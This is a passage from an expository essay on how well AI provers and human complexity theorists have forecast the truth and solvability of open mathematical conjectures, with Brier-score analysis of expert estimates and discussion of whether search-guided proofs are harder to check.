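The model's average forecast was 0.65 for the little-known problems and 0.58 for the better-known ones. This difference was far too small, since the model solved 17 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. The forecasts still had some value within the little-known half, where their AUROC was 0.730. In the better-known half, the one problem the model solved had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest allowed.

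The paper also doesn't report how much computing each problem received. If the copies worked longer on problems with high forecasts, the extra time alone would have led them to solve those problems more often. Khaitan and colleagues write in their main text that attacking only the highest-rated problems would have used computing more efficiently, but they concede in an appendix that the comparison doesn't establish that this would have used less computing.

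### Forecasts on a list the model chose

The model kept only problems it rated at 0.5 or higher, so the study can't show whether its lower forecasts, such as 0.1, are well calibrated. The selection also makes the model look more overconfident than it might be on problems somebody else picked.

Suppose a model looks through 1,000 problems, of which 100 give it a 0.7 chance of success and 900 give it a 0.05 chance. It rates all of them correctly except for a tenth of the hard ones, which it also rates at 0.7. Its list of promising problems then has 100 good entries and 90 bad ones, and it will solve

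(100 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.05) / 190 = 39 percent

of them, although it rated 910 of the 1,000 problems correctly. Anyone who asks a model to suggest promising problems will get a list of this kind, so the poor calibration in the study matters for that use even if selection caused part of it.

Selection may have had the opposite effect on the ranking, because Khaitan and colleagues' list contained no problems that the model rated as hopeless. In VERITAS, the prover that estimated its own chances on competition problems, most of the ranking ability came from identifying theorems it had almost no chance of proving.

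The time limit makes the overconfidence look worse. If the weeks of work after the first two sessions helped at all, the model would have solved fewer than nine problems within the period its forecasts covered.

These forecasts were probabilities of success, and a disproof counted as a success, so they weren't probabilities that the conjectures were true. On one problem rated 0.55, about surfaces of constant mean curvature (the shapes of soap bubbles), the model succeeded by refuting the conjectured bound. The 0.55 doesn't show whether the model considered a proof or a disproof more likely.

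### Success rates depend on the source of the problems

A success rate of 10 percent for one model in one field is weak evidence about other problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures from Bloom's website of problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult ones from the site. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

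In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. With $50 per attempt, the models settled 147 of them, or 30 percent. With $200 per attempt, the best model settled 44 percent of a random sample of 100.

A forecaster might start at 3 percent or 30 percent before reading a problem closely, depending on which collection it came from. A model tested on a mixture of the two collections could therefore achieve a good AUROC just by recognising which problems were famous.

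Published success counts can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues discuss a project that screened 700 Erdős problems and reported 13 results. They point out that 13/700 isn't a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include answers the project found in the literature, and the 700 were open only according to the website's labels.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying settings.

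| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Erdős 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Erdős 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Erdős 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Erdős 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On another 56 conjectures, all 172 of the model's completed attempts failed. The model's chance of success was evidently high on two problems, moderate on a few and close to zero on most of the rest, rather than 3 percent on each.

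A forecaster who could tell these groups apart would be very valuable. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, while the cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost $1,586 in total. Even allowing for a few failed attempts at those five, nearly all of the money went on problems the model didn't solve. The benchmark's protocol doesn't include asking a model for its odds before each attempt, though this would cost almost nothing.

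### A random sample of recent conjectures

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided hand-picked problems. They collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, mostly from February 2026 onward, and used language models to remove those that were not open. They then drew 200 of the remaining papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

GPT-5.6 Sol first tried to prove or refute every conjecture. Those it left unresolved went to a more expensive version of the model, along with the failed attempt, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The median cost per attempt ranged from $0.41 to $1.71, depending on the pass.

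| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 55 |

New copies of each model then reviewed that model's answers, and 84 percent of the answers passed. No expert checked them, and a copy may repeat the original's mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates of newly solved problems.

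The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of 200 published conjectures, but this doesn't show that about a third of published conjectures are false. If counterexamples and proofs failed review about equally often, roughly 58 counterexamples and 47 proofs survived, leaving 95 conjectures undecided. Even if those reviews are all correct, the share of the 200 that are false as written could be anywhere from 29 percent to more than 76 percent.

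The share of conjectures that are false as intended could be much lower. One proposed counterexample, to a conjecture in number theory, was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one point. Authors often exclude such cases without saying so, and some of the models' answers suggested an extra condition that would rescue the conjecture. The reviewing models judged that a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes exploited imprecise wording.

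The experiment may have created some of this imprecision. In the second and third passes, the solver received an extract of the definitions and assumptions instead of the whole paper, and language-model reviewers often found the extracts incomplete. The lower limit for the intended conjectures falls from 29 to 14.5 percent if half of the 58 counterexamples depend on a missing hypothesis, and to zero if all of them do.

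The sample does support caution about the wording of a new conjecture. About 60 percent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were standard examples that a specialist would try early. The conjectures' authors had either not tried them or meant to exclude them, and in both cases the printed statement deserved a lower probability of being true than the idea behind it. Jenne and colleagues add that conjectures in papers include problems nobody has attempted, so these results don't carry over to famous conjectures that have remained open despite decades of attempts.

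Counterexamples outnumbered proofs in the first two passes, but the third pass produced 11 proofs and 6 counterexamples. One would expect this change if the easy refutations are found first and the surviving conjectures are more likely to be true, although the third pass also used a stronger model.

Before the solvers attempted the conjectures, a language model scored each one for how likely it was to be solved in the near term. The conjectures that the solvers went on to prove averaged 0.34, compared with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

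Neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements it proved predicted success in the next pass. The unresolved attempts in the third pass contained a median of eight proved statements, and they made a solution seem close. In one case, the third model found that an approach proposed in both earlier attempts could not work. ChatGPT's high forecasts in geometric analysis had gone wrong in a similar way, when a reduction looked like most of a proof.

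### Scepticism in the zeta-function run

An experiment at Anthropic in August 2026 seems to show the opposite error. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. According to Anthropic, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. No one has proved this, but mathematicians have proved that at least a certain share of them do. Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974, Brian Conrey passed two fifths in 1989, and the record had stood at five twelfths, just under 41.7 percent, since 2020.

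*More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) gives the model's own account of the second session. Sumner began by urging it to take a leap of faith in its abilities. Claude replied that its surviving ideas were known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks or near-tautologies, and added, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." After more encouragement, it agreed to a full-strength search, on the understanding that it would honestly report whatever survived.

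The model set 23 copies of itself to work on different approaches. They had to test each idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but violate the analogous form of the Riemann hypothesis. If an argument also seemed to prove the hypothesis for those functions, it had to be wrong. Most of the ideas failed this test or ran into known obstacles.

The useful result came from a copy that was pursuing something else. It was studying a quadratic form, an expression that assigns a positive or negative number to each test function, and it noticed a consequence for counting zeros. Consider N zeros, with s of them on the line and the others in p symmetric pairs off it. Each zero on the line and each pair off it adds at most one to a certain count, and the count is at least about three quarters of N. So

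s + p ≥ ¾N, while s + 2p ≤ N.

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives s ≥ ½N. So at least half the zeros are on the line, which already beat the record.

Claude responded, "my prior is that it's wrong", and named two steps as likely points of failure. It then sent the argument to three copies of itself that could not see one another's work, and asked each to check a specific way the proof might fail. None refuted it. Another copy found a stronger inequality that raised the bound to two thirds, and a better choice of test functions raised it to 67.2 percent. After ten independent reviews, Claude judged the result "probably true" and recommended that a human expert look at it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the argument, and a Lean proof confirmed it.

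The scepticism may have been reasonable. The session did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, so doubts about that were justified. A surprising claim to beat a record that took eight decades to reach also deserves doubt, and the doubt prompted useful checks. The model's initial expectation of finding anything new does seem too low, but the model never stated it as a number, so it can't be scored as ChatGPT's forecasts can.

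Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. If so, its estimates would be out of date as soon as training ended. The suggestion is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test of it.

The effect of the encouragement is just as uncertain. Anthropic says it seems to have helped Claude overcome its scepticism. Claude says it was useful for broadening the search but no substitute for verification, and calls the episode "a sample of one". The second session also lasted a day and a half, used about 60 copies in total and went much deeper than the first. A fair test would repeat that effort without the encouragement.

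Some researchers already put encouragement in their models' instructions. Moalla and colleagues tell the model in their h1 prover that a problem's difficulty "is irrelevant to your job and must not enter your reasoning". They cite George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. In later passes, Jenne and colleagues told their solvers that a problem being labelled open was no reason to stop. Such instructions keep a pessimistic forecast from cutting an attempt short, but somebody still has to decide which problems to attempt and how much budget to give each one. A forecast made beforehand can inform that decision without appearing in the prover's instructions.

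### Choosing between proof and refutation

A solver with an open conjecture also has to divide its effort between proving and refuting it. None of these systems bases that division on a first estimate of how likely the conjecture is to be true. Jenne and colleagues asked for a proof or a counterexample and left the balance to the model.

*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several kinds of search at once. Some agents work forward from the assumptions, others work back from the conclusion to find what would be enough to prove it, and "adversarial scouts" look for counterexamples. A coordinating agent reads the findings and assigns the next tasks. The scouts mostly test intermediate claims, so a refutation usually changes the planned proof but leaves the theorem itself open.

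One of their problems was a question Joseph Yukich asked in 1989. Suppose n random points in a square each hold an equal share of a pile of sand. Spreading the sand evenly over the whole square has some minimum cost. Yukich knew how fast this cost shrinks as n grows, and he asked whether the cost divided by that rate converges to a positive number.

A square splits into four smaller squares, so a natural plan was to compare the cost for n points with the cost for 4n points. The search for counterexamples showed that even a perfect comparison would not be enough. For example, sin(ln ln n) changes less and less between n and 4n as n grows, but it keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

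The agents turned to a related surface, made by joining opposite edges of the square, for which the limiting number was already known. To transfer the result, they tried to adjust certain functions on the square so that their values matched at opposite edges. A scout found functions for which no adjustment of the proposed kind works. Meanwhile, another agent had worked out that the proof needed only an average over all the functions, not an adjustment of each one. The coordinator changed the task to match, the agents completed the proof, and Lean verified it.

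Huang and colleagues argue that this prevents a failure that proof checking can't detect. An agent stuck on a step may add a condition that makes the step work, try to prove that condition, and then add another. Each result can be correct without bringing the agent closer to proving the theorem.

Huang and colleagues have weaker evidence that the scouts are responsible for their system's success. On two other open problems, their system reached the result and Danus, an agent system without these roles, did not, but the two ran under different conditions. They propose a better test, in which different versions of their system would start from the same stalled proof with the same model and budget.

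*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a benchmark of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures, maintained by Google DeepMind. A solver may prove a statement or its negation, and AlphaProof regularly attempts both across the collection. When an attempt succeeds, it is usually because the Lean statement contains an error. The project has fixed 291 such errors.

In one case, the Lean definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required every coefficient to be odd, including those beyond the polynomial's highest power. Lean treats those as 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. This would make any conjecture about all such polynomials trivially true and any conjecture that one exists trivially false.

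An audit of 100 statements that were not open, such as solved problems and simple test cases, found that 14 did not match their sources. Four of the 14 could not be proved as written. A quick disproof of a formal conjecture is therefore weak evidence against the intended conjecture until someone has read the formal statement carefully.

Success probabilities on the benchmark can also change quickly. Its maintainers drew 100 open statements at random and froze the list, and early runs on modest budgets with AlphaProof and two other systems solved none of them. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen of these now have formal proofs, and one followed from the solution of a related conjecture. The other three had already been settled in the literature, as had six of the problems on Khaitan and colleagues' list. When a forecaster estimates the chance of settling a supposedly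 open problem, a few percent may reflect the possibility that the answer has already been published.

The maintainers plan to let visitors to the project's website vote on how difficult each conjecture is and, separately, on whether it is true, false or independent of the standard axioms of set theory.

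## How experts' odds on open problems have turned out

A language model's odds on a conjecture are hard to judge without knowing how accurate people's odds are. Models also learn from papers and blog posts where experts write what they expect to be true and what they consider out of reach. Anthropic has suggested that such texts may have made Claude too pessimistic about open problems.

Scoring an opinion fairly requires a record of it from before the question was settled. Few mathematicians record their opinions this way, and fewer express them as numbers. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, is an exception. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several questions on which complexity theorists had published their views.

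### Williams's estimates

Many of these questions concern 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each involving at most three of n variables. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The conjecture P ≠ NP is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

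The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is much stronger than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, there is a fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong version (SETH) concerns k-SAT, where each condition can involve up to k variables. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which 2^((1−ε)n) steps are not enough to solve k-SAT. SETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP.

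Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, estimated the odds of several open conjectures in his 2018 paper "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity". He gave P ≠ NP an 80 percent chance of being true, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) 70 percent and its strong form (SETH) 25 percent. He gave only 5 percent to L ≠ RL, the claim that random choices help algorithms with very little memory. He warned that the numbers weren't rigorous and that their order mattered more.

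Williams had doubted SETH since before it had a name. He told Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that other NP-complete problems had algorithms much faster than trying everything, and he saw no reason why SAT should be different. His attempts to refute SETH failed, but he used ideas from them to solve other problems, including a notorious one about circuits. He added that Impagliazzo had deliberately called SETH a hypothesis rather than a conjecture, to provoke thought about a claim that could turn out true or false.

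Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, objected in *NP is Hard* (2018) that a 20 percent chance of P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". Williams and others had argued that the field's past surprises should make people less sure of the conventional view. Fortnow replied that this was like expecting to win the lottery because other people have won it, since the argument ignores all the theorems that came out as expected. He also pointed out that the field's big surprises had come before the early 1990s. Since then, he said, some proofs had been surprising, such as the proof that a fast algorithm can recognise primes, but the theorems themselves had not.

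Theorists had proved few results of the kind that a proof of P ≠ NP would require, and some took this as a reason to doubt the conjecture. Fortnow thought the shortage was natural, because showing that a problem is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms, while showing that it is easy takes only one.

### Believing without a proof

In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Boaz Barak (2012) defended confident belief in unproved claims about computational hardness, writing that "there can be such a thing as too much skepticism in science". He imagines the simplest world in which a claim is true and the simplest in which it is false, and favours whichever fits more naturally with what people already know. A claim gains support when researchers independently confirm its consequences.

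Barak tried this on two claims that divided the experts. One was Uriel Feige's hypothesis about random 3-SAT problems with so many conditions that almost none has a solution. Feige proposed that no efficient algorithm can certify, for most of these problems, that no solution exists. His hypothesis implied that certain other problems are hard even to solve approximately, and other researchers later proved some of those consequences without it. Barak guessed that the hypothesis was true. The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't settle the question, because it is much too slow to count as efficient in Feige's sense.

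The other claim was the unique games conjecture, which concerns equations that each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell systems where nearly all the equations can hold at once from systems where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as 3-SAT, in the sense used for P versus NP. Barak guessed that the conjecture was false. Researchers had constructed several families of examples meant to be hard, and a single general method solved them all efficiently. But the conjecture is true, and its proof was among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) described the manuscripts as solving 372 major open problems.

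Barak's 2012 guess is a poor guide to what experts thought just before the proof. In January 2018 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra published a breakthrough on the conjecture, and a reader commented on Fortnow's post that the result had changed their view from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true".

Barak's emphasis on *confirmed* consequences matters because people often count unconfirmed ones as support. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, complains that mathematicians defend a conjecture by listing the other conjectures it would imply, although a long list might mean that the conjecture is too strong to be true. Probability theory supports Pak, since a conjecture can't be more probable than any of its consequences. Williams told Peterman that SETH was convenient to believe because it implied that textbook algorithms for many unrelated problems were the best possible.

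Gasarch's polls measure opinion in the field as a whole. In the first, published in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 36* (2002), 61 of 100 respondents thought P ≠ NP, 9 thought P = NP, and 22 had no opinion. The share who thought P ≠ NP rose to 83 percent in Gasarch's *The Second P =? NP Poll* (2012) and 88 percent in a third poll in 2019.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Williams, at 80 percent, and Fortnow, at nearly 100, would each have counted as one vote for P ≠ NP. If everyone in the field gave P ≠ NP a 60 percent chance, the poll could be unanimous.

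### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH and released a Lean-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own, independent refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

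Both algorithms count all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm works for k-SAT with any fixed k. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is

2^(C n log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. ETH requires the exponent to be at least some fixed multiple of n. Here the multiple is C log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows and so eventually falls below any fixed c. This refutes ETH, and SETH with it.

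The multiple shrinks very slowly. With C = 1 and base-2 logarithms, it is still 0.97 when n is a million. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a short note with a program to reproduce its figures, Stefan Szeider calculated that the algorithm just tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no experiment on real formulas could have given a hint that ETH was false. Similarly, the Mertens conjecture holds for every number anyone has checked but fails somewhere far beyond them.

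By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gives a somewhat slower algorithm. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are now studying OpenAI's proof with Williams, the best-known sceptic of its strong form, in a collaboration OpenAI arranged.

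Many results in the field have the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Fortnow notes that these problems may still be hard, although the argument for it no longer holds. The algorithm also does not speed up every problem in NP. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Scoring the estimates

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) is a note that Gasarch wrote about two years before he published it. In it he stated his belief in three hardness claims, all of which AI systems have since refuted.

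Apart from ETH, the claims concern problems that ordinary computers solve every day. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero, and Gasarch believed that no algorithm does much better than n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and he believed that it takes about n³ steps.

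| Claim | Recorded view | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Williams: 70% likely to be true; Gasarch: true | False |
| SETH | Williams: 25% | False |
| L ≠ RL | Williams: 5% | False |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | Gasarch: true | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| APSP needs about n³ steps | Gasarch: true | False: n^2.9995 is enough for integer weights |
| Unique games conjecture | Barak: false | True |
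| P ≠ NP | Williams: 80%; Fortnow: nearly 100% | Open |

Gasarch credits himself with one correct prediction out of four, on the unique games conjecture. His old note doesn't mention that conjecture, so the record from the time covers only the other three predictions, none of which was correct.

The predictions about 3SUM and APSP were also only narrowly wrong. For a billion integers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6 percent smaller than n², ignoring constant factors. If Gasarch had predicted that nobody would find a substantially faster method, he would still be right.

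Three of the conjectures Williams gave odds on have been settled, and his squared errors were 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025. Their average, his Brier score, is 0.185, which is better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50 percent each time. But the estimates for ETH and SETH aren't separate tests, since one algorithm refuted both.

A single outcome reveals very little about calibration. Imagine two theorists who both give claims like ETH a 70 percent chance. One is well calibrated, and 70 percent of such claims turn out to be true. The other is overconfident, and only half of them do. Someone who doesn't know which theorist they are dealing with, and starts at even odds, sees one claim fail. This happens 30 percent of the time with the calibrated theorist and 50 percent with the overconfident one, so the chance that the theorist is overconfident rises to

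0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5 percent.

If the theorist is overconfident, it takes about 34 unrelated claims on average to become 95 percent sure of it. Complexity theory has hardly that many famous open questions.

Williams's estimates also imply a probability for P ≠ NP if ETH is false. He gave P ≠ NP 80 percent and ETH 70 percent. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, the probability that P ≠ NP is true and ETH is false is 80 − 70 = 10 percent. The probability that ETH is false is 30 percent. Someone who held exactly these beliefs and learned only that ETH was false should therefore have cut the probability of P ≠ NP from 80 percent to 10/30, or about 33 percent.

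That would be an overreaction to the news, because the new algorithm is still far slower than P = NP would require and doesn't extend to all of NP. How a hypothesis fails can matter as much as whether it fails, and a list of separate percentages doesn't record how. The calculation also shows why Williams was right to warn against taking the exact figures too seriously.

### Claims that only a refutation can settle

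Another reason not to draw conclusions from the run of failed hardness claims is that, until somebody proves P ≠ NP, ETH and similar claims can be settled only if they are false. A single algorithm would be enough to refute ETH, but a proof of ETH would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated claims of this kind a 70 percent chance of being true, and seven of them are. Until P versus NP is resolved, researchers can refute the three false claims but can't confirm the seven true ones. Once those three are refuted, the forecaster's Brier score on the settled claims is 0.49, although the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over all ten and would score 0.21.

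In an earlier talk, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams called SETH false and joked that "the chances I'll be proved wrong in my lifetime are nil". He understood that this was a safe prediction, because proving him wrong would have meant proving P ≠ NP.

The unique games conjecture is different because it is only a claim that one problem is at least as hard as others. Researchers could prove it without settling P versus NP, and it is the only one of the four claims in Gasarch's list that turned out to be true.

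### Truth and timing

Experts have been worse at predicting when a problem would be solved than at predicting the answer. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses some of the results in OpenAI's October release. One is a proof of Erdős and Turán's conjecture that any set of positive integers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask had proved the case of three terms in 2020. Gasarch thought that people might prove the case of four terms but that longer sequences were out of reach. OpenAI's proof covers every length.

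In another result, OpenAI's model proved that van der Waerden numbers grow faster than earlier bounds had shown. These numbers measure how far one can colour the whole numbers before an evenly spaced sequence of a single colour must appear. "I am not surprised at the result," Gasarch wrote. "I am surprised that the result has been proved." He would have given the statement a high truth probability and a low success probability. Both estimates would have been reasonable, but the second turned out wrong. However, he described these expectations after the proofs came out, so they are weaker evidence than his old note on ETH.

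In May 2026 OpenAI refuted the conjectured answer to Erdős's problem of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gasarch suggested at the time that such AI results might stay rare, because this one was a counterexample and the mathematics it needed already existed. By August OpenAI had solved ten more open problems, and Gasarch (2026) concedes in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that his suggestion "did not age well". He also recounts a conversation on 1 September in which he and Fortnow agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize problem for a while. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September.

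A forecaster can also fail to consider the outcome that occurs. The usual way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications, and researchers have spent decades lowering the exponent. Google DeepMind brought it down to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he then expected either that somebody would improve on 2.25 or that nobody would for a long time, in which case he would start to suspect that it was the best possible. He had not considered that anyone might prove 2.25 optimal, but in late November OpenAI did so for methods built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

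That proof and both companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, also show that some hardness results are now within reach. If more follow, the claims experts see settled will be a less one-sided sample.

Forecasters who specialise in dates did no better than the theorists on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before Alpöge announced his proof in November. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Such a date is usually a median, with half of the probability on earlier years, so the forecasters may have given 2026 a small but respectable chance, and one early solution can't show that they were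 badly calibrated.

Before the news, traders on a prediction market gave a 5 percent chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028. Within a week, the price rose above 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. The Riemann hypothesis has no known bearing on whether P equals NP, so the jump reflected the traders' greater confidence in the provers rather than new evidence about the answer.

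Forecasts of when a conjecture will be proved go out of date, while forecasts of whether it is true need not. The calculation behind a heuristic argument for Goldbach's conjecture is as good now as it was in 1923. An estimate that a proof is decades away depends on who is working on the problem and with what tools, and a model trained on such estimates would repeat them even after the tools had changed.

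### Which outcomes people remember

Fortnow's 2018 lottery argument also applies to the events of 2026. Suppose perfectly calibrated experts give each of 100 conjectures a 95 percent chance of being true. When all 100 are settled, about five will have turned out to be false. News stories and blog posts will focus on those five, so anyone who judges the experts from memory will conclude that they are usually wrong.

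The ETH result was the sort of surprise that Fortnow had said the field no longer produced, since the theorem itself was unexpected. Other results that autumn went as expected. OpenAI's release included a proof that L = RL, to which Williams had given a 95 percent chance, and it attracted much less comment about anyone's judgment. A fair test would compare the answers to all 372 problems in the release with what specialists had expected. Nobody has collected those expectations, and specialists who now know the answers can't supply them reliably.

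Predictions about timing suffer from the same bias. Fortnow mentions that AI solved under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it. A pessimist who predicted failure on every problem would have been right more than 90 percent of the time, but would be remembered for being wrong about the unique games conjecture.

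## Whether guided search makes proofs harder to check

A prover's estimates determine which lemmas it tries, and so which lemmas end up in the finished proof. The kernel checks that proof without using the estimates, but a person who wants to understand the proof has to follow the route the search took.

### How guidance could obscure a proof

There are at least two ways to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One proof factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1). Any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so their product is divisible by 6. Another proof checks each of the six remainders that n can leave on division by 6. A program can complete the second proof by routine calculation, but only the first explains the result. The first also suggests that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24.

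Most value functions learn from whether a search succeeded or how many steps it took, so their training does not favour the factorisation. *Nazrin* (2026), which describes a small prover for Lean, notes that its training data teaches the system to find proofs, not to present them. The problem is worst for formal proofs, because the kernel accepts any valid proof, however hard it is to read. An informal proof has to convince a human reader, who can object to a confusing step.

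Choosing lemmas because they are easy to prove can also hide the idea behind a proof. A search that minimises total effort will replace one hard general lemma with a dozen easy special cases if the dozen take less work altogether. Each case may be simple to check, but a reader who has checked them all may still not know why the theorem is true. This can happen in both formal and informal proofs.

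A numerical score doesn't include the reasons for it. If a prover drops a decomposition because it is predicted to take too much work, the finished proof doesn't record that decision. This doesn't weaken the proof, but later researchers don't learn which routes looked bad or why. The loss is greater for unproved claims, where the score may be the only support. A mathematician can study the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture and look for a connection it missed, which isn't possible with only a score of 0.9.

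An unproved claim may even pass for a result if its estimated probability is high enough. Using such a claim in a Lean proof requires a "sorry", an extra axiom or an added hypothesis, and a reader can search for all of them. In an informal proof, a phrase such as "a routine calculation shows" may hide the gap, and checking that calculation could take days.

### How small doubts accumulate

Someone who checks an informal proof by hand can be wrong about any step. If each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof is right is

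0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To be 99 percent sure of a proof with about 100 steps, a reader would have to be about 99.99 percent sure of each step. Even at an average of one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely to be wrong than right.

Formal proofs avoid this because the kernel checks every step, but the statement may still not mean what its author intended. If the statement relies on ten definitions, each with an independent 99 percent chance of meaning what its author intended, the chance that all ten do is about 90 percent. This doubt doesn't grow with the length of the proof, because definitions that appear only inside the proof don't affect what the theorem means.

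Mathematicians are nevertheless confident in many long informal proofs. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) argue in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that this is because most proofs are networks rather than single chains, so a conclusion with two separate lines of support can survive an error in one. A chain of twenty steps, each with a 1 percent chance of error, fails 18 percent of the time. If the conclusion instead has two independent lines of ten such steps, and either line is enough to support it, both fail only 0.9 percent of the time.

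In their model, a reader starts with a mild belief in every claim of a proof and keeps reconsidering the claims one at a time. If the error rate per step is ε, each connected claim the reader currently believes multiplies the odds in favour of the claim being reconsidered by (1 − ε)/ε, and each one the reader disbelieves divides them by the same factor. If ε is 1 percent, this factor is 99, so a claim with two believed neighbours and one disbelieved neighbour has odds of about 99 to 1, before counting the initial belief. A claim becomes more credible when its premises hold and also when it leads to conclusions the reader already finds plausible.

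Viteri and DeDeo applied the model to 48 proofs from Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and to four texts by human authors. With a 1 percent error rate, belief in the final theorem rose above 99 percent for most of the Coq proofs. Belief in the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims, reached 98.9 percent. A single chain of that length would be free of errors about once in 10^54 tries. For Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, belief reached only 94.1 percent, partly because a text written for specialists leaves out some uses of common lemmas, so its network has fewer connections.

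In the model, readers also become convinced of one tightly connected part of a proof while still doubting the rest, which is a reason to divide long proofs into self-contained parts. Beyond a certain point, giving more weight to plausible consequences lowers readers' final belief, because claims that share a premise stop reinforcing one another.

This is a model of what readers come to believe, and readers can be wrong. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a proof with a fatal error might inspire the same confidence. They had no collection of flawed proofs, so they could not test whether such proofs have a different structure.

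### Errors that nobody can locate

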